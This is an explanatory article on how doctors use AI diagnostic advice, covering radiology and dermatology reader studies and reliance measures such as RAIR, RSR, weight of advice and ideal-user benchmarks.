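# How doctors use AI advice in diagnosis, and what simplified laboratory tasks can show about it

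## What happens when a doctor gets a diagnosis from an algorithm?

In AI-assisted diagnosis, a doctor uses software trained on past cases to help decide what is wrong with a patient. The software might report, for instance, that a shadow on a lung is probably cancer. The doctor still makes the final decision, so the software can help the patient only through what the doctor does after seeing its output. Researchers call that behaviour reliance. They distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude, because a doctor may distrust a tool and still follow its advice.

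A thoracic radiologist (a doctor who specialises in images of the chest) with 16 years of experience looked at a chest X-ray from a 71-year-old man's health check-up and called it normal. In a later session, the radiologist saw the image again, this time with an AI system's score of 89% and a coloured map over the lungs that was redder where a tumour was more likely. The radiologist changed the answer and drew a box low on the right side, where the diaphragm overlaps the lung. A CT scan, which shows the body in slices, revealed a mass 6.8 centimetres across at that spot, and laboratory tests on the tissue confirmed that it was cancer.

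The opposite happened with a 65-year-old man's X-ray. A radiologist with 17 years of experience correctly marked a 3-centimetre mass in the right upper lung as cancer, but withdrew the mark after a weaker AI system rated the image normal. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance. If the radiologist in the first case had dismissed the correct warning, that would have been under-reliance.

Both men's X-rays come from an experiment at Seoul National University, which the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) described in *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023). Thirty radiologists and trainees judged 120 X-rays, half of which showed cancer, first alone and then with AI help. One group used a system trained on a full set of images, the other used a system trained on a tenth of that set, and nobody knew there were two systems. With the stronger system, doctors found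 63% of the tumours, up from 53% alone, and correctly cleared 94% of the normal cases, up from 88%. Doctors using the weaker system did not improve, which suggests that the gain came from the advice and not just from a second look. The stronger system was right on all of the easiest images but only 39% of the hardest.

### The forms that advice takes

The simplest advice is a mark on the image, such as an outline or a heat map. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these products, covers such marks in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on software that directs a doctor's attention to possible abnormalities. The doctor still has to decide what the marked area is. The absence of a mark is also advice, as the 65-year-old's X-ray shows.

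Other systems name the finding and attach a confidence score. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, gave 19 veterinary radiologists X-rays of dogs and a list of 33 possible findings. Each finding had a score from 0 to 100%, and a red triangle marked those that scored 60% or higher. This cutoff makes findings at 59% and 60% look quite different on the screen, although their scores are nearly the same.

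A score of this kind is not necessarily a probability. If a system gives a true probability of 80%, about 80 of every 100 such cases have the disease, and a doctor can weigh that figure against other evidence. Many scores are not guaranteed to match how often the disease occurs, and Fogliato and colleagues warned their participants of this.

Showing doctors more of an algorithm's output does not always help them. In *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces*, Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists the output of one chest X-ray product as text, text with a score, or text with a score and a coloured overlay. Text alone significantly improved detection of lung nodules and masses. The study was small, and 25 seconds per case may have been too little time to use the richer displays. Even so, the result is a reason to test whether a display helps before assuming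 that it does.

A language model instead gives its advice as an argument in prose, sometimes with citations that the doctor can look up. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, set up a version of GPT-4 to read a written case, rank five possible diagnoses and suggest seven next steps. The model then compared its analysis with the doctor's and commented on where they agreed and disagreed. Such an answer gives the doctor more to check than a heat map does, and also more reasons to accept the advice.

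In radiology, the written answer is often a draft report. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that drafts one from the image, earlier scans and the clinical context. Errors in these drafts can be hard to spot because they read like ordinary medical prose. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) gives examples of invented content in reports on the X-ray of a 29-year-old man with chest discomfort. One model's report included comparison statements of the kind used for follow-up scans, and another's inferred medical information. In a blinded review of 600 cases by nine radiologists, *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) found slightly more critical errors in AI drafts than in the original reports.

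### Who answers first

In the human-first order, the doctor commits to an answer and then sees the advice. Radiologists call software used this way a second reader, where "reader" means whoever interprets the image. In the AI-first order, the doctor gets the advice before committing to an answer. Usually the advice appears beside the image from the start, in which case the software is called a concurrent reader. According to the European Society of Thoracic Imaging's guide *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, most commercial products have been validated for one of these two roles.

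The worry about AI-first is that doctors will anchor, or stay close to whatever they saw first. Fogliato and colleagues tested for this by assigning 11 radiologists to AI-first and 8 to human-first. When the software flagged a finding, the AI-first radiologists called it present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the human-first radiologists.

The 60% threshold helps isolate the red triangle's influence. Among AI-first radiologists, the share of findings called present rose from 20% for scores just below the threshold to 48% for scores just above it. Among human-first radiologists, it rose from 25% to 40%, though they changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the advice. Part of the rise must therefore come from the X-rays themselves. A better measure of the triangle's influence is how much larger the rise was in the AI-first group, a sizeable difference of 13 percentage points.

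The distinction between the two orders is less clear when a doctor converses with a language model. In the human-first half of the experiment by Everett and colleagues, doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The instructions told the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. The model's second opinion is a poor check on the doctor's answer if that answer has influenced it.

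### Ground truth, sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

To judge whether advice was right or wrong, researchers need an accepted answer for each case, called the ground truth. In the Seoul study, it came from CT scans and laboratory examination of tissue. Often no such test is available, and researchers use the judgment of a panel of experts instead. Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present if at least half of 10 to 13 radiologists had seen it, but those radiologists agreed only weakly with each other. When a participant in that experiment was counted as wrong for overriding the software, they had sometimes just agreed with the minority of a divided panel.

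Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test calls positive. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test calls negative. Neither one tells a doctor how often a warning is right, because that also depends on prevalence, the share of people in the group who have the disease. Suppose an AI system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each:

| | 100 X-rays, 50 with cancer | 1,000 X-rays, 10 with cancer |
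|---|---|---|
| People with cancer flagged | 45 | 9 |
| People without cancer flagged | 5 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 8% |

The software is the same in both columns, but a doctor who accepts every flag will do well in the left one and raise 99 false alarms in the right one. This matters for research because experiments usually resemble the left column, while screening clinics resemble the right. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, 95 of the 220 women had cancer. When the researchers reweighted their results to a prevalence of 0.6%, closer to that of ordinary screening, only 2.7% of the women recalled when the AI read first would have had cancer, and 3.0% of those recalled when a human read first.

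Low prevalence also makes plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, misleading. Only about 7% of the possible findings in the dog X-rays were present. Someone who marked every finding "absent" would have scored 93%, higher than the radiologists in both groups (91% and 90%) and just below the software (94%).

### Four kinds of study

A laboratory task is a simplified decision that stands in for clinical work, often with participants who are not clinicians. For *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2022), Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues recruited more than 1,100 people online, most of whom did tasks such as assigning a painting to its period or spotting sarcasm in a forum post. The advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, sometimes shifted at random. Some people read that it came from an AI system, others that it came from humans, and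 the researchers told everyone that the source was 80% accurate. Since only the label differed, any difference in behaviour must come from the label. But the setting that allows this control has no patient, no medical training and nothing at stake beyond a small bonus.

In a reader study, such as the Seoul experiment, clinicians diagnose stored cases whose answers the researchers already know. Each doctor can judge the same images with and without help, and the FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that memory fades. Researchers also include extra diseased cases, because a realistic sample would contain too few. The FDA warns that doctors may notice that disease is unusually common and adjust, and that they may read differently when they know that no patient's care depends on the answer.

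Written-case studies do the same with text instead of images. Everett and colleagues ran a randomised trial that assigned 70 physicians to the AI-first or human-first order, but the doctors worked through case descriptions in a one-hour online session.

In a randomised trial in the clinic, chance decides which patients' doctors get the AI. RSNA's *AI Improves Lung Nodule Detection on Chest X-Rays* reports a trial of this kind, in which the software significantly improved detection in routine work. Random assignment makes the two groups of patients comparable, so a difference in their results is good evidence of the AI's effect. But investigators have less control over the advice than in a laboratory, because they cannot ethically give false diagnoses to doctors treating real patients. They may also need a very large number of patients if the disease is rare. Patients whom the doctor clears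 often have no further test, so investigators cannot always tell whether the doctor was right.

An observational study records what happens when a clinic starts using the software. The setting is real, but staff, patients and equipment may change at the same time, which makes it difficult to isolate the software's effect. Sometimes the workflow makes this easier. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a breast-screening programme that used the AI's output only after two radiologists had finished reading. If they had agreed not to recall a woman but the software flagged her, an arbitrator reviewed the case. This found 0.7 to 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women, all of which the two readers had missed. It could not show how those readers would have behaved if they had seen the flags.

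### Two older lines of research

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about which of two methods better predicts how people will fare. As Grove and Meehl later defined them, the formal method puts the facts through an equation or a table, while the informal method relies on a human judge's conclusion, reached "in the head". The formal method repeatedly predicted better. In his 1996 preface, excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 136 studies and wrote that no more than 5% favoured the clinician.

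Meehl compared clinicians with formulas, but a radiologist with an AI system can draw on both. If the system is usually more accurate than the radiologist, overriding it could make diagnoses worse unless the radiologist does so mainly when the system is wrong.

Researchers can observe that choice with a method from the psychology of advice-taking. In a judge-and-adviser experiment, a person (the judge) answers a question, hears an adviser's answer and then answers again. Researchers compare the judge's two answers to see whether the judge moved towards the advice, and how far. In a study by Vodrahalli and colleagues that used this design, participants changed their answers more often when the advice came from the source most of them thought was better at the task, which was AI for paintings and other people for sarcasm. When they did change an answer, they moved by similar amounts for either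 source. The researchers got similar results from dermatologists deciding whether to take a tissue sample from a patch of skin.

The Seoul experiment uses the same design, with radiologists as judges and software as the adviser. The design requires doctors to give a first answer before they see the advice. If the AI's output is on the screen from the start, there is no record of what the doctor would have said alone, so the influence of the advice is much harder to see.

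Researchers have also studied real clinics the least. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 health professionals each. Twenty-six were surveys, 17 took place in simulated settings and 2 in real clinical ones. In 12 of the 45, the researchers wrote the advice themselves instead of using a working AI. So to learn how doctors use an algorithm's advice, we also need to know whether findings from people sorting paintings, or radiologists reading stored X-rays, apply to a doctor with a patient waiting.

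## How is reliance on AI advice measured?

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had participants rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. To measure reliance, they recorded whether the same participants changed their answers after seeing the AI's.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues conclude in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025) that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. Questionnaires are therefore a poor substitute for watching behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system did follow its recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.43, so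 stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the advice. When Schemmer and colleagues highlighted the words behind an AI system's answers, people followed more of its correct advice. Their average trust rating hardly differed (4.40 with highlights and 4.45 without), so a hospital that only surveyed its doctors could miss a change like this.

### One hundred invented cases

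Suppose a doctor answers 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows cancer. After each answer, the doctor sees an AI system's answer and then answers again. When the AI's answer matches the doctor's first answer, the doctor always keeps it.

| Before the advice | Cases | What the doctor does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | Keeps all 60 answers | 60 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | Keeps 7, switches in 3 | 7 |
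| Only the AI right | 20 | Switches in 12, keeps 8 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps all 10 answers | 0 |
| Total | 100 | Switches in 15 | 79 |

The doctor alone would have got 70 cases right, and the AI alone 80. With the AI's advice, the doctor got 79. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have got 90, because in the other 10 cases neither had the right answer.

Researchers could describe this doctor's reliance in at least four ways:

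| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases | 85 ÷ 100 = 85% |
| Switch rate | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the AI disagreed with the first answer | 15 ÷ 30 = 50% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the doctor was first wrong and the AI right | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept ÷ cases where the doctor was first right and the AI wrong | 7 ÷ 10 = 70% |

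The agreement rate of 85% overstates the doctor's reliance on the AI, because 70 of those 85 matches would have happened without the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises this objection to measures that count agreement as reliance.

Some researchers calculate agreement separately for right and wrong advice, but this doesn't remove the problem. Our doctor ended up agreeing with 13 of the AI's 20 wrong answers (65%) and rejecting only 8 of its 80 right ones (10%). In 10 of the 13 cases where the doctor agreed with a wrong answer, the doctor had already made the same mistake unaided. The advice changed a right answer to a wrong one in only the other three, yet the agreement rates alone could make the doctor look like someone who believes whatever the software says.

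The switch rate avoids this by leaving out the cases where the two agreed from the start, but it doesn't show whether the switches improved the doctor's accuracy. The doctor would have finished with 85 right answers if all 15 switches had been from wrong to right, but only 65 if 10 had been from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. The agreement rate has the same weakness. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who accepts 70% of the answers from an AI that is right 70% of the time could finish with an accuracy anywhere from 40% to 100%.

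### Why RAIR and RSR belong together

Schemmer and colleagues devised RAIR and RSR to separate good switches from bad ones. Both measures leave out cases where a person's first answer matches the AI's advice. If a doctor and the AI both say "cancer" and the doctor's final answer is still "cancer", nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes these cases for the same reason.

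A perfect score is 100% on both measures. Our doctor's RAIR of 60% means that they under-relied on the AI in 40% of the cases where they could have, and their RSR of 70% means that they over-relied on it in 30% of the cases where that was possible. The doctor therefore seems a little too reluctant to accept the AI's advice, although they earlier seemed to believe all of it.

Either number is easy to misread alone. Someone who always switches has a RAIR of 100%, and someone who never switches has an RSR of 100%, but neither has shown any ability to judge the advice. For example, Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people on an online platform to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose 16 reviews so that the AI was right about exactly half. Among people who saw no explanation of the advice, RSR was 71.9%, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that people could recognise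 wrong advice.

The RAIR in that group suggests otherwise. People switched in 29.6% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong (the RAIR), and in 28.1% of the cases where the AI was wrong and they were right. These rates are nearly identical, so people were mostly keeping their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong. With highlighted words, the two rates were 38.9% and 30.6%, a weak sign that people were telling good advice from bad (the rise in RAIR was on the border of statistical significance). Our invented doctor's rates are 60% and 30%, a much clearer difference.

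If an AI is usually right, people can raise a combined score for appropriate reliance just by following its advice more often, even if they get no better at spotting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and there was no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

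The two measures can also move in opposite directions, so RAIR alone can make a type of explanation look better than it is. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation.

Even together, RAIR and RSR are limited because each rests on few cases, and those cases differ from person to person. In our example, RAIR uses 20 of the 100 cases and RSR uses 10. For a typical participant in the hotel-review experiment, each probably uses about four. An expert who is wrong only about the hardest images has a RAIR based on harder decisions than a novice's, so a lower RAIR doesn't necessarily mean the expert is worse at taking advice.

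RAIR and RSR leave out cases that may also matter to patients. An AI that agrees with a doctor's mistake could make the doctor more certain and less likely to order another test. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) tried to capture such effects in six studies with more than 300 clinicians. In most of the studies, clinicians rated their confidence before and after the advice. The score for appropriate reliance counts a case where the clinician and the AI were both right only if the clinician's confidence rose, and a case where both stayed wrong only if it fell.

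The average score was 28%, which Cabitza and colleagues classify as "poor". A clinician who is rightly certain from the start and stays certain gets no credit, so this score doesn't mean that clinicians handled 72% of cases badly. Suppose our doctor's confidence rose in 9 of the 60 cases where both were right and never fell where both were wrong. The doctor would score 12 + 7 + 9 = 28%, despite getting 79 of 100 cases right.

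### Numerical answers

Doctors sometimes give a number instead of a yes or no. A doctor who first puts the chance of cancer at 20% can move part of the way towards an AI's estimate of 80%. Weight of advice measures how far:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor first estimates a 20% chance of disease, the AI estimates 80%, and the doctor's final estimate is 35%, the weight of advice is (35 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. With yes-or-no answers these are the only possible values, so the average weight across disagreements equals the switch rate, which is the share of disagreements in which the doctor changed to the AI's answer.

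Like the switch rate, weight of advice doesn't show whether the advice was good. The average can also hide differences between doctors, since an average of 0.5 could mean that every doctor moved halfway towards the advice, or that half adopted it and the other half ignored it. The measure is also misleading when the first estimate is close to the advice. A doctor who moves from 50% to 54% after advice of 52% has a weight of 2, although the estimate barely changed. If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero.

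### The cost of asking for a first answer

The switch rate, weight of advice, RAIR and RSR all need the first answer that a judge-and-adviser experiment records. Our doctor matched wrong advice 13 times, and without the first answers, researchers couldn't separate the 3 mistakes that resulted from the advice from the 10 that the doctor would have made anyway. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 collected answers in two or more steps.

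Asking for that first answer may change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, and Schemmer and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain the low RAIR in their experiment. Having already worked through the case, people may also be better prepared to notice a bad suggestion. Both effects would make them follow the AI less than if they had seen its answer immediately.

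Schoeffer and colleagues found this pattern when they re-examined an experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, in which people identified everyday images such as animals and vehicles. People who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI less often. This brought their agreement rate closer to 59%, which was the AI's accuracy and so the rate at which someone with perfect judgement would agree with it. But their final answers were less accurate, so they were worse at choosing when to agree.

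Much of the software used in clinics shows its output from the start, so a RAIR from an experiment in which people decide before seeing the AI's advice may be too low for doctors who use that software.

The ways around this problem all have drawbacks. Researchers can compare separate sessions with and without the AI, as in many reader studies. But doctors sometimes change their minds between sessions without any advice, so some apparent switches will just be inconsistency. A control group that reads twice without AI can show how common this is. Researchers can also randomly assign some doctors to work with the AI and others without it. This shows the effect on average accuracy, but not which individual answers the advice changed. Tejeda and colleagues instead built a statistical model to infer how much people relied on the AI without asking for a first answer, but the accuracy of those estimates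 depends on how good the model is.

### When following wrong advice is reasonable

RAIR and RSR score a decision by whether the advice turned out to be right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that judging reliance this way leads to contradictions, and our example contains one. The doctor with AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the doctor should have followed the advice more, but the doctor also agreed with wrong advice in 13 of the 21 final errors, which suggests following it less.

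Doctors don't know at the time which advice is wrong. Suppose our doctor knows that the AI is right in 20 of every 30 disagreements but can't tell which 20. The best available policy is to switch to the AI's answer every time. This gives 80 right answers, one more than the doctor actually got, but an RSR of 0%, because the policy counts as over-reliance in every disagreement where the doctor was right and the AI was wrong.

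Schemmer and colleagues agree that if an AI's errors have no detectable pattern, people should always follow it when it is better on average. They designed their measures for tasks where people have some chance of spotting the errors, but the measures can't show whether anyone could have spotted a particular error.

Whether a doctor should follow advice also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the earlier screening example, the software flagged 108 people, of whom only 9 had cancer. A doctor who orders a further scan for all 108 follows wrong advice 99 times. But suppose that missing a cancer does as much harm as 20 needless scans. Ignoring all the flags would then do as much harm as 180 needless scans, while following them all leads to only 99. Unless the doctor has other evidence, following the flags is the better choice, so it would be a mistake to count those 99 scans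 as irrational.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the advice proved right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether following the advice was a good choice when the decision was made. Guo and colleagues provide a way to measure strategy-graded reliance.

### The ideal user as a benchmark

Guo and colleagues compare real people with an ideal user, who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer. The ideal user knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and chooses the one with the higher expected score. The score can be the number of right answers, or can give more weight to some errors, such as missed cancers.

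To see how this works, suppose that the software in our example also displays high or low confidence, and that this is the only clue to who is right when the two disagree:

| AI's confidence | Disagreements | AI right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Low | 12 | 5 | 7 |

The ideal user switches to the AI's answer when the displayed confidence is high and keeps the first answer when it is low. Switching gives 15 right answers and keeping the first answer gives 7. Adding the 60 cases where both the first answer and the advice were right makes 60 + 15 + 7 = 82 right answers. The ideal user still follows wrong advice 3 times, as often as our doctor, and rejects right advice 5 times. Using the confidence display better would not prevent these errors.

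Guo and colleagues also calculate a baseline, which is the score from always following whichever of the two is better on average. Here the AI is better, so the baseline is 80. Choosing case by case could therefore add at most 2 right answers, not the 10 one might expect from the ceiling of 90.

Our doctor got 79 right, 3 fewer than the ideal user. A shortfall like this can come from switching too often or too rarely, or from switching in the wrong cases. To separate these two causes, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal user who must switch exactly as often as the real person. Our doctor switched 15 times, while the unrestricted ideal user switched 18 times. Limited to 15 switches, the ideal user would switch only on high-confidence advice, keep the first answer in the other 3 high-confidence cases, and get 80 right on average.

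So 2 of the 3 lost answers come from switching too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and the third comes from switching in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. To compare experiments, they divide each loss by the gap between the ideal user and the baseline. In our example that gap is 2, so the reliance loss is 1.0 and the discrimination loss is 0.5.

By this standard, our doctor under-relies on the AI, following it in 50% of disagreements when the ideal user would follow it in 60%. Schoeffer and colleagues use a different rule, under which people over-rely if they agree with the AI more often than the AI is correct. Our doctor agrees with the AI in 85% of cases and the AI is correct in 80%, so the same doctor over-relies under that rule. The rules conflict because the agreement rate includes the 10 cases where both were wrong. A claim that doctors rely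 on AI "too much" or "too little" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

### What the split reveals

The two losses have different remedies. A doctor who switches too rarely may only need to learn how accurate the AI is, while one who switches in the wrong cases needs help recognizing which answers are doubtful.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. In one, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal user would have, but found that this explained very little of the gap between their performance and the ideal user's. Most of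 the gap came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling people to be more sceptical in general would probably not have helped much.

Another experiment, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, used hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal user, drawing on both the AI's advice and the participants' own answers, would have done almost no better than the AI alone. The experiment could compare ways of presenting advice, but it was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together than either alone. Researchers can check how much the ideal user could gain before they blame the participants or the display for poor results.

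In the remaining experiment, people predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the advice had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. As with the everyday images, answering first improved how often people followed the AI, but not their choice of when to follow it.

The method has its own weakness, because researchers must decide what the ideal user could have known. In our example, the only clue was a display with two settings, so we could count how often the AI was right at each. Real X-rays are all different, so researchers can't count how often an AI is right about images exactly like a given one. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues used an upper estimate, in which the ideal user in effect knows the right answer to every case in the data.

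That choice can change which of the doctor's problems looks larger. If we give our ideal user the same knowledge, the benchmark rises from 82 to 90 and the doctor's shortfall from 3 to 11. Of those 11 lost answers, 5 now come from switching too rarely and 6 from switching in the wrong cases. Discrimination is now the larger problem, although the doctor has done nothing differently. Guo and colleagues repeated their analysis with a more cautious benchmark, which groups similar cases together, and reached the same conclusions. Researchers who used only the upper estimate could blame doctors for missing clues that weren't there.

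## Do doctors follow AI advice too much or too little?

Doctors follow AI advice both too much and too little, sometimes in the same session. When researchers deliberately give doctors wrong advice, many accept it. When doctors give their own answer first and then see correct advice, most of those who were wrong keep their answer. The number of times doctors make each mistake depends partly on how many chances the experiment gives them to make it, which helps reconcile these results.

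### Accepting wrong advice

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such images but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but some participants were told that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

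Radiologists did 40% better when the advice was right than when it was wrong, and the other doctors did 38% better. Among the radiologists, 28% were wrong both times they got wrong advice, and another 28% were right both times. The other doctors were misled more often, with 42% wrong both times and 17% right both times.

The 40% gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. Nobody in the experiment read the X-rays unaided or gave an answer before seeing the advice, so some of the doctors who seemed misled might have made the same mistake on their own.

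Accuracy dropped more steeply in a 2023 experiment with mammograms (X-rays of the breast). Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade the images on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists were shown suggested grades that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

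The design made the advice unusually easy to believe. The radiologists first read ten mammograms on which every suggestion was right, then a set of 40 with 12 wrong suggestions. Sánchez points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) that this 30% error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. Sánchez concludes that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but that the experiment can't show how large the effect is in routine screening. Another mammography experiment from 2023, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, had a similar result. Radiologists had a 78% chance of being right when the suggestion was right and a 72% chance of being wrong when it was wrong.

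Later work added the missing comparison with unaided reading. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British breast-screening programme interpret 60 mammograms alone, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The set included 14 cancers that the tool had missed, for which the misleading advice was just the absence of a mark. The typical reader found 71% of these cancers (about 10) alone but only 39% (5 or 6) with the tool.

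The tool's false alarms had no such effect. On 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 21% alone and 39% with its help. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that the AI had marked in three places. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI's help. The marks carried suspicion scores of just 35%, 35% and 10%, which may have reassured the readers.

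Another possible explanation for both results is that readers had become more reluctant to call anything suspicious by the second session. That would have made them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. A control group that read twice without AI could have tested this, but the experiment didn't have one.

According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan secretly shifted 30% of a working AI system's grades by one category and showed the results to six breast radiologists. The radiologists followed the shifted grade 36% of the time when they saw the advice first. Answering before they saw it gave them little protection, as they then changed a right answer to the shifted grade in 34% of cases.

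Advice in prose can mislead doctors as well. In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's diagnoses. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate such output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six diagnoses. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning than the others, after statistical adjustment. That difference is an average over all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three.

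### Rejecting right advice

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) compared the harm from relying on AI too little with the harm from relying on it too much. The 125 participants were radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees from ten countries. In each of three sessions, they looked at the same 50 head CT scans and decided whether each patient had bleeding inside the skull. They had no AI in one session, the AI's answer in another, and the answer with marks on the scan in the third.

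Rejecting correct advice hurt performance more than accepting wrong advice did. Participants tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain, which is when they most needed it. The marks on the scan reduced this under-reliance but didn't eliminate it. The average participant was 28, so the problem isn't limited to senior specialists attached to their own judgement.

*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues, describes a 2025 experiment in which eight radiologists looked for prostate cancer in MRI scans from 75 patients and answered before and after seeing an AI's advice. Biopsies had confirmed the patients' diagnoses. The radiologists were right 63.2% of the time alone and 66.2% with the advice, while the AI alone was right 69.3% of the time. On average, a radiologist's first answer differed from the AI's for 22.6 patients, and the radiologist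 switched to the AI's answer for only 4.6 of them.

AI advice influenced dermatologists even less. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions by placing a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant". The dermatologists then saw an AI system's rating and could move the slider. The AI was wrong about 5 of the 24 images, and the researchers had told the dermatologists that it was about 80% accurate. The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, although always following the AI would have raised it to 79%.

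The table shows what happened when only the doctor or only the AI was right at first. The dermatologists' figures are group totals, while the radiologists' are averages per person, calculated from the published results.

| | Dermatologists, skin lesions | Radiologists, prostate MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI right at first | 1,384 | 13.6 |
| Doctor switched to the right answer (RAIR) | 139 (10%) | 3.6 (27%) |
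| Only the doctor right at first | 569 | 9.0 |
| Doctor kept the right answer (RSR) | 487 (86%) | 8.0 (89%) |
| Right answers missed by rejecting advice | 1,245 | 10.0 |
| Right answers lost by accepting advice | 82 | 1.0 |

In both experiments, under-reliance led to at least ten times as many errors as over-reliance. But this comparison exaggerates the harm of under-reliance, because overruling the AI also protected the doctors from bad advice. The average radiologist overruled the AI 18 times and was right in 8 of those cases. Following the AI every time would have gained the radiologist 10 right answers and lost 8, a net gain of only 2 in 75. The dermatologists would have benefited much more from always following the AI. They would have gained 1,245 right answers and lost 487, which would have raised their accuracy by 14 percentage points.

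Some of the dermatologists' apparent errors were indecision. Küper and colleagues counted an answer as right only if the slider was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one. A doctor who stayed at 50 was therefore counted as wrong both before and after the advice, without ever choosing the wrong diagnosis.

Still, the dermatologists showed little sign of telling good advice from bad. They gave up a right answer in 14% of the cases where the AI was wrong, but gave up a wrong answer in only 10% of the cases where it was right. On average they moved the slider about a tenth of the way towards the advice, and only slightly further when the advice was right.

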